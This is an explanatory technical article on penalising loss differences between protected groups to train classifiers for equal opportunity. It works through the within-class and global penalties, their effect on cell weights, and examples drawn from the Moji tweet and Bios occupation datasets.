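# Training for equal opportunity by penalising loss differences between protected groups: the within-class and global penalties

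## What is equal opportunity, and why can a model not be trained on it directly?

Equal opportunity is a standard of fairness for classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. A classifier meets the standard when it correctly identifies members of a category equally often, whatever their gender, race or other protected characteristic. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the standard and proposed meeting it by adjusting the decisions of a finished model. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead changed the training, adding a penalty for differences between groups to the quantity that training minimises.

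Recruiters often browse candidates' websites to learn their occupations, and a classifier can do some of this work by predicting an occupation from a biography. Each occupation is a class, women and men are protected groups, and the examples that share a class and a group, such as the female surgeons, form a cell. Suppose the data contain 100 female and 400 male surgeons, and the classifier labels 60 of the women and 320 of the men as surgeons. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of a class's true members that the model assigns to that class. Here it is 60 percent for women and 80 percent for men.

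A recruiter who relies on this classifier will find 380 of the surgeons. Women are 16 percent of those 380, though they are 20 percent of the surgeons in the data. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) proved in *Bias in Bios* that whenever the minority gender in an occupation also has the lower TPR, its share of the correctly recognised members is smaller than its share of the occupation. In real classifiers, they found that the gap between women's and men's TPR correlated with the share of women in the occupation, at 0.71 to 0.86 across three kinds of model. The gap persisted after they deleted first names and gendered pronouns from the text.

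### Equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues started from decisions with two outcomes, one of which is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Let Y be a person's true class, Ŷ the predicted class and A the protected group. Equal opportunity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it in either group. It places no requirement on how the classifier treats people who would default. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the classifier wrongly accepts the same share of people who would default in each group. Demographic parity, an older and simpler idea, compares overall acceptance rates and ignores whether people would repay.

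A worked example in Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page on machine learning, shows how these conditions differ. A college has 80 majority applicants, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority applicants, 15 of them qualified. Its model accepts 14 qualified majority applicants and 6 qualified minority applicants. Both groups have a TPR of 40 percent, so equal opportunity holds. Demographic parity fails, because the overall acceptance rates are 17.5 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority. Equalised odds also holds, but only because the model accepts no unqualified applicants from either group. If it also accepted 9 of the 45 unqualified majority applicants, the false positive rates would be 20 percent for the majority and zero for the minority, so equalised odds would fail while equal opportunity would still hold.

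Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Second, when the true outcome is correlated with group membership, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier. Equal opportunity and equalised odds always allow a perfect classifier, but they rely heavily on the labels. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that if past discrimination decided who counts as "qualified", a model can satisfy either condition and still pass that discrimination on.

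### From one favoured class to every class

Occupations have no single advantaged outcome. Shen and colleagues therefore let every class take its turn as the positive one and require

P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = 1) for every class y.

With two classes, this is the same as equalised odds. If class 1 is the positive class, the model either classifies a member of class 0 correctly or produces a false positive, so the recall of class 0 is one minus the false positive rate. Groups with equal recall in both classes therefore have equal true positive and false positive rates.

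With more than two classes, the equivalence no longer holds. A confusion matrix lists, for each true class, how often the model predicts each possible class. The recalls are on its diagonal, and the other entries are the different kinds of mistake. The every-class condition requires only the diagonal to match between groups. A classifier could recognise 70 percent of female and 70 percent of male surgeons, label the remaining women "nurse" and the remaining men "physician", and still satisfy the condition. With the 28 occupations used in later experiments, equal recall requires 28 equalities between two groups. Full equalised odds requires 28 times 28, of which 756 are independent because each row sums to one.

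Whether that freedom matters depends on the use. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, give the example of predicting how soon a released prisoner will reoffend. Predicting three years for someone who reoffends after one is a much worse error than predicting three for someone who reoffends after two, so they want the rate of each error to match across groups. They think equal diagonals may be enough when every outcome is good, as when a college sorts admitted students into an honours programme, a scholarship or ordinary admission.

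Researchers also disagree about the name. Putzel and Lee call the diagonal condition multiclass equality of opportunity. Grazioso and colleagues hold that equal opportunity does not generalise beyond two classes, and call the condition "Diagonal Equality". *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older usage. It lists the condition as equal opportunity and treats multi-class equalised odds as a separate condition. The diagonal condition is the same under either name, and a hiring tool that satisfies it may still assign women's and men's misclassified biographies to very different classes.

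### Why training needs a substitute for TPR

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which works out how a very small change in each parameter would alter some measure of error, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A model can't be trained on TPR directly this way because gradient descent needs a measure that responds to very small changes in the parameters, and TPR does not.

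Suppose a cell contains two female surgeons. The model assigns the correct class, "surgeon", a probability of 0.90 for the first. For the second, it assigns 0.45 to "surgeon" and 0.55 to "physician". It predicts the most likely class, so it gets one right and one wrong, and the cell's TPR is 50 percent. If a training step raises 0.45 to 0.46, the model has improved, but its prediction is the same. TPR stays at 50 percent until the probability passes 0.5, then jumps to 100 percent. The slope of TPR is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

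Cross-entropy loss, the usual training measure, doesn't have this problem, because it changes whenever the probability that the model gives to the correct class changes. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a confident right answer adds little to the loss. A probability of 0.90 contributes 0.105, while 0.45 contributes 0.799, which makes the average for the two surgeons 0.452. Raising 0.45 to 0.46 lowers the average to 0.441.

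Optimisation methods that search over yes-or-no decisions can tackle the counting problem directly, but they scale badly to large datasets. The dominant approach, according to Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, is to replace the count with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that training can minimise instead. Several surrogates are in use.

- The simplest averages the probabilities instead of counting decisions. A comparison method in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does this in each batch, the small sample of data that a training step processes. For the two surgeons it would give 0.675 in place of 50 percent.
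- Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, study S-shaped curves that imitate the jump from "no" to "yes" and can be made as steep as one likes.
- Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, a method for training ensembles of decision trees, use cross-entropy on the true members of the favoured class as a stand-in for the rate at which the model misses them.

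Shen and colleagues also chose cross-entropy, which is convenient because training already computes the loss of every example, and the loss of a cell is the average of those losses. But cross-entropy is still a surrogate, and *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) points out that any surrogate other than the step function itself leaves a gap between the unfairness that training reduces and the unfairness in the decisions. Song and colleagues add that, in two-class problems, combining a surrogate that is sound for accuracy with one that is sound for fairness does not necessarily lead to the best decisions, because the result depends on how the two interact.

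### Notation

Write p(y,a) for the share of the training data that lies in the cell of class y and group a. Let L(y,a) be the average cross-entropy loss in that cell, L(y) the average over all examples of class y, and L the average over everything. In training, Shen and colleagues compute these averages on each batch. The larger averages are weighted sums of the cell losses:

L(y) = Σₐ p(y,a) L(y,a) / Σₐ p(y,a)

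L = Σ p(y,a) L(y,a), summed over all cells.

Ordinary training minimises L. The method minimises L + λ × penalty, where the penalty weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The within-class penalty (EO_CLA) adds up the absolute differences between each L(y,a) and its L(y). The global penalty (EO_GLB) uses L in place of L(y).

### The two datasets

Shen and colleagues tested both penalties on two collections of English text. One of them, Moji, consists of tweets in two classes, happy and sad, and two groups, African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Half of the 100,000 training tweets are happy and half are in AAE, but the happy and sad tweets are split very unevenly between the two groups.

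| Share of training data | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Because the training data is skewed, a model could be right on 80 percent of it by looking only at the variety of English and calling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad. The same shortcut would be right half the time on the development set, used for choosing among models, and on the test set, which each hold 8,000 tweets split equally among the four cells. The cell sizes in the table also affect L(y), which weights each cell's loss by its number of tweets. If happy AAE tweets had a loss of 0.3 and happy SAE tweets 0.8, the loss of the happy class would be 0.4, much closer to the loss of the larger cell than to that of the smaller.

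De-Arteaga and colleagues built the Bios dataset for their study of occupations. They searched a large public archive of web pages for lines in which a name comes before a phrase such as "is a nurse". They took the occupation from that first sentence and the gender from the pronouns, and gave the classifier only the remaining text. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Shen and colleagues had to collect the pages again and found a few missing, so they used about 257,000 biographies for training, 40,000 for development and 99,000 for testing. Gender is recorded as binary, which both teams acknowledge is a simplification. The test set is also imbalanced, unlike Moji's.

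### Measures of fairness and performance

GAP, the main measure of unfairness, takes the TPR difference between the two groups in each class, squares it, averages the squares over the classes and takes the square root. Suppose a model has three occupations. Its TPRs for women and men are 60 and 80 percent for surgeons, 85 and 75 for nurses, and 78 and 76 for teachers. The differences are 20, 10 and 2 points, so

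GAP = √((20² + 10² + 2²) / 3) = √168 ≈ 13.0.

The plain average would be 10.7. Squaring gives more influence to the classes with the largest gaps and stops a gap against women in one occupation from cancelling a gap against men in another. Each class counts equally whatever its size, so in Bios a gap among the roughly 350 rappers in the test set weighs as much as the same gap among the nearly 30,000 professors.

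Task performance is reported as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. Macro F1 averages the scores of the separate classes. Micro F1 pools all decisions first, and equals accuracy when every example has exactly one label. The two can differ widely on Bios, where a model that stopped identifying any rappers correctly could lose about 3.6 points of macro F1, one twenty-eighth of the total, but no more than about 0.35 points of micro F1.

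Fairer models are often less accurate, so some comparisons combine accuracy and fairness into a single figure. DTO, the distance to the optimum, treats the two as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance to an ideal point. If fairness is 100 minus GAP, a model with 75 percent accuracy and a GAP of 11 has a DTO of 27.3 when the ideal point is 100 on both. If the ideal point is a more realistic accuracy of 82 percent with no gap, the same model's DTO is 13.0, so DTO figures are comparable only when they share an ideal point. Each figure also describes one chosen model, while most methods offer a range of trade-offs as λ or a similar setting varies, so the rule for choosing the model can change which method scores best. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compared four methods for reducing bias on a version of Bios, under seven rules for choosing a model, and each method had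 the best DTO under at least one rule.

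## How does the within-class penalty change what the model learns?

Within each class, the penalty adds weight to the group with the higher loss and takes the same amount away from the group with the lower loss. The data and the loss of each example stay the same. Shen and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary loss, so that training minimises

L + λ Σ |L(y,a) − L(y)|, summed over every class y and group a.

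Training is unchanged if λ is zero. When λ is positive, a model can lower the total either by predicting better or by bringing group losses closer to their class average. As in GAP, every class has the same influence on the penalty whatever its size, although large classes have far more influence on L.

### One training step

Shen and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 examples. A step with the penalty goes as follows.

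1. The model assigns probabilities to the classes for every example in the batch, and the training program computes each example's cross-entropy loss.
2. The program sorts the losses by class and group, then averages them for each cell, each class and the whole batch.
3. It adds up the distances between the cell averages and their class averages, multiplies the sum by λ, and adds the average loss of the batch.
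4. It takes a step of gradient descent on this total.

The program uses the group labels only to sort the losses. The labels are not an input to the model, so the finished classifier needs no information about anyone's gender or race. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) included the penalty in *fairlib*, an open-source library of bias-reduction methods that uses PyTorch to compute the gradients.

### Why group sizes cancel when there are two groups

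Since L(y) depends on group sizes, the penalty might seem to depend on them too. With two groups it doesn't. Let q be the share of class y that belongs to group 0. Then

L(y) = q L(y,0) + (1 − q) L(y,1).

Subtracting this average from each group's loss gives

L(y,0) − L(y) = (1 − q) [L(y,0) − L(y,1)]

L(y,1) − L(y) = −q [L(y,0) − L(y,1)].

The two absolute values add up to (1 − q + q) times the difference between the groups, so the class contributes exactly

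|L(y,0) − L(y,1)|.

The larger group's loss is always closer to the class average than the smaller group's, but the two distances add up to the same total whatever the groups' relative sizes. In the earlier example of happy tweets in Moji, the losses are 0.3 and 0.8 and the class average is 0.4, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5. If the groups were the same size, the average would be 0.55 and each distance would be 0.25, which also gives a total of 0.5.

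### From the penalty to cell weights

Ordinary training gives each cell a weight equal to its share of the data, p(y,a). Suppose group 1 has the higher loss in class y. The part of the objective that concerns this class is then

p(y,0) L(y,0) + p(y,1) L(y,1) + λ [L(y,1) − L(y,0)].

Collecting the terms for each group gives

[p(y,0) − λ] L(y,0) + [p(y,1) + λ] L(y,1).

The worse-off group has an effective weight of p(y,a) + λ, and the better-off group has p(y,a) − λ. These weights are constant as long as the same group remains worse off, so the gradient is the sum of the cells' gradients with the same weights. A training step with the penalty is thus an ordinary step on reweighted data, and the program recomputes the weights for every batch.

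Suppose a model is trained on data with two classes and two groups. Class A makes up 90 percent of the data and class B 10 percent, and each class is split equally between the groups. The model does much better on class A.

| Cell | Share of data | Loss | Distance from class average | Weight at λ = 0.04 | Weight of one example, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, group 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
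| Class A, group 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| Class B, group 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Class B, group 1 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.80 |

The class averages are 0.25 and 1.20. The four distances add up to a penalty of 0.5, which is also the sum of the two gaps, 0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is 0.345, so the objective is 0.345 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.365. Multiplying each loss by its new weight and summing also gives 0.365.

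The weights of class A still add up to 0.90 and those of class B to 0.10. The penalty only moves weight between groups within the same class, so it does not directly address the model's much higher loss on class B.

The shift is 0.04 in both classes, but it has a much larger effect in the small one. The worse-off cell has about 1.2 times the weight of the better-off cell in class A, and nine times in class B. The effect depends on the size of λ relative to the cell's share of the data. If λ were above 0.05, the better-off cell of class B would have a negative weight, so training would increase its loss. Shen and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on Moji, which is larger than the share of every cell, and λ = 0.01 on Bios, where the penalty adds up 28 gaps and most cells are small.

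The size of the gap has no effect on the size of the shift. If the losses in class B were 1.00 and 1.01, the weights would still be 0.01 and 0.09.

These weights depend on the losses, whereas simpler reweighting methods use only the number of examples. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) gives the groups within a class equal total weight throughout training. That would change nothing in the example, because the groups are already the same size, even though the model does worse on group 1 in both classes.

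### What the new weights discourage

For each class, the penalty adds λ times the gradient of the worse-off group's loss and subtracts λ times the gradient of the better-off group's. These two parts cancel for any parameter change that would lower both losses equally, so the penalty affects only changes that help one group more than the other.

The shortcut in Moji, treating AAE as a sign of happiness, is a change of this kind. The cell shares are 0.40 for happy AAE tweets and 0.10 for happy SAE tweets. If relying slightly more on the shortcut lowers the loss of happy AAE tweets by one unit and raises the loss of happy SAE tweets by one unit, the net benefit in ordinary training is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 units, so training strengthens the shortcut. When happy SAE tweets have the higher loss, λ = 0.15 gives both cells a weight of 0.25, and the net benefit is zero. With a larger λ, training weakens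 the shortcut for as long as happy SAE tweets have the higher loss. The same calculation applies to sad tweets with the groups swapped.

Han and colleagues' fixed weights would also be 0.25 for each of these cells. In this simplified case, balancing the numbers is enough to remove the incentive, but the penalty can go further if a gap remains.

The new weights also change the probabilities that the model learns. A sufficiently flexible model learns how common each class is when every example counts in proportion to its weight. In the four-cell example, each text from group 1 counts 1.80 times if it belongs to class B and 1.09 times if it belongs to class A. For texts that clearly come from group 1 and belong equally often to both classes, the model would therefore learn a probability of 1.80 / (1.80 + 1.09), or 62 percent, for class B. For similar texts that clearly come from group 0, the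 figure would be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.91), or 18 percent. If a text could equally well come from either group, the weights average to one in both classes and the probability stays at 50 percent.

In effect, the model requires less evidence to put a text in class B when the text resembles those of group 1. Song and colleagues describe the same kind of adjustment for a related two-class objective that penalises differences in decisions instead of losses. When the classifier has no access to the group label, the best decision rule under equal opportunity still depends on how likely a member of the favoured class with the given features is to belong to each group. A classifier trained this way can therefore treat the groups differently without receiving a group label, and its probabilities no longer match how often the classes occur. The figures of 62 and 18 percent assume that the weights stay fixed,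 and they would move closer together if the gap closed and the average shift in the weights shrank.

### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, the group sizes no longer cancel. Suppose a class has three groups with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the penalty and how far each group's weight moves from its share of the data, for three sets of group sizes.

| Group shares within the class | Class average | Penalty | Shift, loss 0.2 | Shift, loss 0.4 | Shift, loss 0.9 |
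|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.67λ | −0.67λ | +1.33λ |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.29 | 0.81 | −1.8λ | +0.9λ | +0.9λ |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.78 | 1.08 | −0.9λ | −0.9λ | +1.8λ |

The losses are the same in every row, but the middle group's weight rises in one row and falls in the others. The direction depends on whether the group's loss of 0.4 is above or below the class average, which the largest group influences most.

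The shifts follow a general rule. Let s(a) be +1 if group a's loss is above the class average and −1 if it is below. Let q(a) be the group's share of the class, and S the sum of all the s(a). The weight of group a then moves by

λ [s(a) − q(a) S].

The part with S arises because changing any group's loss also changes the class average. When two groups have unequal losses, one loss is above the average and the other below, so S is zero and the shift is plus or minus λ. The objective extends to more groups, but the simple weights depend on S being zero, which is guaranteed only with two groups. Shen and colleagues say that their proof "naturally extends" to more groups, but they tested the method only with binary attributes.

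Other methods avoid giving large groups this influence over the average. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduces FairDRO, which penalises the standard deviation of the group losses within each class and counts every group equally, whatever its size. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the absolute difference, so this is the within-class penalty up to a constant factor. With more groups, the weights shift in proportion to the distance of each group's loss from the unweighted average. A group whose loss is slightly above average gains only a little weight, whereas the within-class penalty would treat it like the group with the highest loss.

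Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, instead compare each group with a chosen reference group and give each comparison its own penalty weight. To choose these weights, they score candidate models on accuracy and on the gaps that remain. They try averaging the gaps with weights based on population, averaging them equally, and taking only the largest. Population weighting can leave a large gap for a small group, while with the maximum, improvements for any group but the worst-off don't affect the score. They note that researchers haven't agreed on how to combine the gaps.

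### When the two losses meet

Training with the weights in the four-cell example should lower group 1's loss in class B relative to group 0's. If the losses cross, so that group 0 has the higher loss, the weights swap: group 0's rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and group 1's falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Training then favours group 0 until the losses cross again.

An absolute difference penalises overshooting equality as much as falling short of it, so the push reverses when the gap between groups changes sign. Nakamoto and colleagues instead use a signed difference, the reference group's average probability minus the other group's, among people who truly have the outcome. This penalty always pushes in the same direction, so they have to choose weights that stop the push near equality. They point out that with extremely large weights, the best solution under their objective is to assign a probability of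 zero to everyone in the reference group and one to everyone in the other groups.

The shift stays at full strength however small the gap is, so training with a fixed step size tends to oscillate around equality instead of settling there. The effect over many steps depends on the average weight. Suppose that weights of 0.03 for group 0 and 0.07 for group 1 would hold the two losses in class B equal. With λ = 0.04, no single step uses those weights. But if group 1 has the higher loss in three steps out of four, its average weight is 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.07, and that of group 0 is 0.03.

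Random variation between batches can also flip the sign of the measured gap. A cell with 5 percent of the data has about 102 examples in a batch of 2,048. If both cells are this size and their individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of about 0.14. A true gap of 0.4 would almost never appear reversed in a batch, but a true gap of 0.05 would appear reversed about 36 percent of the time. The average shift would then be only about 0.28λ, so batch noise makes the penalty weaken gradually as the gap approaches zero. The noise is much worse in rare classes. A Bios batch of this size has about seven rappers, women and men together, so the direction of the penalty for that class can depend on one or two biographies.

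Jung and colleagues saw the group weights in FairDRO oscillate when group losses fluctuated. They computed the weights from error rates over the whole training set. To smooth them, they moved each weight only part of the way to its new value, in steps that shrank to zero by the end of training. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, smoothing cut the average TPR gap between women and men from 5.76 to 1.99 points, but accuracy fell from 81.55 to 79.23 percent, so part of the gain may reflect a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the gap fell only from 5.50 to 5.20 points and accuracy hardly changed.

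They also tried directly penalising the largest difference in cross-entropy between groups. Adult and COMPAS have two groups each, so this is the within-class penalty, except that the ordinary loss gives every cell equal weight. This penalty left gaps of 4.86 points on Adult and 8.55 on COMPAS, both larger than with smoothed weights. The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because FairDRO also sets its weights using error rates instead of cross-entropy.

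### Absolute and squared differences

A squared difference would avoid the sudden flip, since its slope shrinks to zero as the gap closes. In *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, Bechavod and Ligett (2017) proposed absolute and squared versions of an earlier fairness penalty, which compares how far the members of each group lie, on average, from the boundary between the two predicted classes. They added the squared version to give the penalty a well-defined slope at zero.

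The drawback is that a squared penalty generally doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose that ordinary training would leave a gap of 0.4 between the two losses in class B, and that reducing the gap to d raises the ordinary loss by 0.025 (d − 0.4)². Closing the gap completely would raise that loss by 0.004. The table shows the gap that minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty, for each penalty.

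| λ | Gap with penalty λ\|d\| | Gap with penalty λd² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 |

Near a gap of zero, closing the gap further raises the ordinary loss at a rate of 0.02 per unit. An absolute penalty falls at a constant rate of λ as the gap closes, so any λ of at least 0.02 closes the gap completely. A squared penalty falls at a rate of 2λd, where d is the size of the gap, and this rate drops below 0.02 before d reaches zero. The squared penalty therefore leaves a gap that shrinks as λ grows but never disappears, unless ordinary training would have produced equal losses.

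The threshold of 0.02 is a Lagrange multiplier. If training had to minimise L while keeping the two losses equal, the multiplier would be the required shift in weights. In this example, it changes the ordinary weights of 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.03 and 0.07, the averages that the alternating steps produced. Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, explain how a larger λ can give the same result. When the difference is exactly zero, the sign in the gradient can take any value from −1 to 1, and λ times that value equals the multiplier, so the value is 0.5 when λ = 0.04.

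Zhou and Lange state that, for a convex problem (one where every local minimum is also global), an absolute penalty with a weight above the largest multiplier has the same solution as the strict rule, while a squared penalty reaches it only as the weight goes to infinity. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) adds that a penalty that gives the exact solution at a finite weight must in general have a kink there, as the absolute value does at zero. Reaching exact equality at a finite λ therefore means accepting the abrupt flip in the weights.

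The convex result also requires the penalised difference to be linear in the parameters, apart from a constant. Bechavod and Ligett's absolute penalty meets this condition because it uses distance from a straight boundary. The difference between two cross-entropy losses does not meet it, even in logistic regression. The conclusion still holds for logistic regression if no multiplier exceeds the share of the smallest cell, because the weights that keep the losses equal are then all zero or positive, which makes the weighted loss convex.

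Shen and colleagues trained small neural networks, for which the problem is not convex, but Zhou and Lange give a weaker result that covers such cases if the losses are smooth enough. If a model is a local minimum under the strict rule and meets standard curvature conditions, it is also a local minimum of the penalised objective once λ exceeds the largest multiplier. Training may still reach a different local minimum where the losses are unequal.

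## What changes when every group is compared with the overall loss?

The global penalty pushes the losses of all cells towards a single value, so it acts on differences between classes as well as between groups. Shen and colleagues proposed it because the within-class penalty ignores differences between classes, which can be large when some classes are much rarer than others. They replaced the class average with the average loss over all the data, so training minimises

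L + λ Σ |L(y,a) − L|, summed over every class y and group a.

The paper describes the change as adding a constraint to equal opportunity that brings the losses of different classes together. But the formula still has only one sum. A group's loss within a class can be far from the overall loss L because the whole class is hard or because the group does worse than the rest of the class, and a large difference between classes can completely hide the difference between groups.

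### How the weights change

Shen and colleagues derived cell weights only for the within-class penalty, but similar steps work for the global one. Let s(y,a) be +1 if a cell's loss is above L and −1 if it is below, and let S be the sum of these signs over all cells. The penalty is then

Σ s(y,a) [L(y,a) − L] = Σ s(y,a) L(y,a) − S L.

Multiplying by λ, adding L, and writing L as Σ p(y,a) L(y,a) turns the whole objective into

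Σ [p(y,a)(1 − λS) + λ s(y,a)] L(y,a).

The expression in square brackets is the cell's weight. The penalty adds λ if the cell's loss is above L and subtracts λ if it is below. The factor 1 − λS rescales the ordinary weights so that the final weights still sum to one.

In the four-cell example, the overall loss L is 0.345. Both cells of class A have losses below L and both cells of class B have losses above it, so S is zero.

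| Cell | Share of data | Loss | Distance from L | Within-class weight, λ = 0.04 | Global weight, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, group 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Class A, group 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Class B, group 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.655 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Class B, group 1 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.055 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The distances add up to a global penalty of 1.90, compared with 0.5 for the within-class penalty. Class B's total weight rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Within each class, however, the two groups have the same weight, so the penalty does not prioritise group 1, even though that group has the higher loss in both classes.

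The global penalty also affects the model's probabilities differently from the within-class penalty. It gives each example of class B a weight of 1.80 and each example of class A a weight of 0.91, whatever the example's group. For a text that belongs equally often to both classes, a flexible model would learn a probability of 1.80 / (1.80 + 0.91), or 66 percent, for class B. Under the within-class penalty, that probability was 62 percent for texts clearly from group 1 and 18 percent for those clearly from group 0. The global penalty makes the model more likely to choose the rare class in both groups, which should raise recall for that class but also produce more false predictions of it.

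The signs do not always cancel. If group 0 of class B had a loss of 0.25 instead of 1.00, L would be about 0.31 and only group 1 of class B would be above it. S would be −2, and the weights would be 0.446 for each cell of class A, 0.014 for group 0 of class B and 0.094 for group 1. The penalty would then give group 1 of class B more weight than group 0, much as the within-class penalty does.

### When the gap between groups has no effect

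With two groups, a short identity shows when the penalty acts on the gap between them. Let m be the midpoint of a class's two group losses, which is their plain average whatever the group sizes. The class contributes

|L(y,0) − L| + |L(y,1) − L| = max( |L(y,0) − L(y,1)|, 2|m − L| ).

If L lies between the two losses, their distances from L add up to the gap between them. Their midpoint m is then at most half the gap from L, so 2|m − L| is no larger than the gap. If both losses are on the same side of L, their distances add up to 2|m − L|, which is no smaller than the gap because m is at least half the gap from L. In either case, the sum equals the larger of the gap and 2|m − L|.

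For class A, the gap is 0.10 and twice the midpoint's distance from L is 0.19. For class B, the figures are 0.40 and 1.71. The penalty is the sum of the larger figure from each class, 0.19 + 1.71 = 1.90.

With two groups, a class's within-class term equals the gap between the groups' losses, so the global penalty is never smaller than the within-class one. It is also harder to bring to zero, because every cell must have the same loss. On Bios, with 28 occupations and two genders, that takes 55 equalities, while the within-class penalty needs only 28. A model could have equal losses for women and men in every occupation and still have a large global penalty because its loss is higher in some occupations than in others, which equal opportunity allows.

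Suppose training moved both losses in class B to 1.20. Their midpoint and L would not change, so the global penalty would stay at 1.90, while the within-class penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The gap between the two losses could also grow without raising the global penalty. If the losses in class B were 0.40 and 2.00, the global penalty would still be 1.90, even though the gap would be four times its original size.

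The gap between two groups in a class starts to affect the global penalty once L lies between their losses. If training brought the losses to 0.30 and 0.40 in class A and 0.30 and 0.60 in class B, L would be 0.36. Both penalties would then be 0.40 and would produce the same weights. The two penalties are also equal, with any number of groups, when every class has the same average loss. They should therefore act alike on Moji, where happy and sad tweets are equally common, provided that neither class is much harder than the other. They could differ much more on Bios, whose largest occupation is more than 80 times the size of its smallest.

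Squaring the distances would remove the blind spot. A class would then contribute

½ [L(y,0) − L(y,1)]² + 2 (m − L)²,

which adds the two parts together instead of taking the larger one. A smaller gap would always lower the first part, although in a class far from L the second would still dominate. In class B the two parts are 0.08 and 1.46.

### Groups of different sizes

Even when the gap itself has no effect, adding the same λ to two cells of different sizes changes the balance between them. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists the number of women and men in each occupation of the Bios training data. Shen and colleagues used λ = 0.005 for the global penalty on this data, half the value they used for the within-class penalty. The table shows an illustrative case in which the training set is a single batch, both groups of rappers have losses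 above L, both groups of nurses have losses below it, and S is zero.

| Cell | Biographies | Ordinary weight | Weight with global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female rappers | 88 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Male rappers | 823 | 0.32% | 0.82% |
| Female nurses | 11,189 | 4.35% | 3.85% |
| Male nurses | 1,127 | 0.44% | −0.06% |

Male rappers have about nine times the weight of female rappers in ordinary training, but only about 1.5 times with the penalty. In a rare class with a high loss, the global penalty therefore comes close to balancing the groups, and it can reduce a gap that it does not measure. It has the opposite effect for nurses, where it subtracts the same amount from the weights of both men and women. This hardly changes the women's weight but makes the men's negative.

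The smallest cells are the first to get negative weights, although Han and colleagues present these weights as an aggressive way to stop a model from favouring over-represented groups. In Bios, 22 of the 56 cells each hold less than 0.5 percent of the training data, and under these assumptions each would have a negative weight whenever its loss was below L.

### Three or more groups

With three groups, the global penalty can be smaller than the within-class one. Suppose class A makes up 10 percent of the data and has three equally large groups with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Class B makes up the rest, and all three of its groups have a loss of 0.4.

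As in the earlier three-group example, class A contributes 0.80 to the within-class penalty and class B adds nothing. The overall loss is 0.41. Class A's group losses differ from it by 0.21, 0.01 and 0.49, and class B's each differ by 0.01. These differences sum to a global penalty of 0.74, which is lower than the within-class penalty.

This happens because absolute distances have the smallest sum when measured from the median. With two losses, every point between them gives this smallest sum, including the class average. With three, the average can differ from the median, and L may be closer to the median than the average is. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) compares eight measures of how much outcomes differ and finds a similar change. All eight are equivalent for two outcomes, but many of them are not for three or more.

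### Separate penalties for groups and classes

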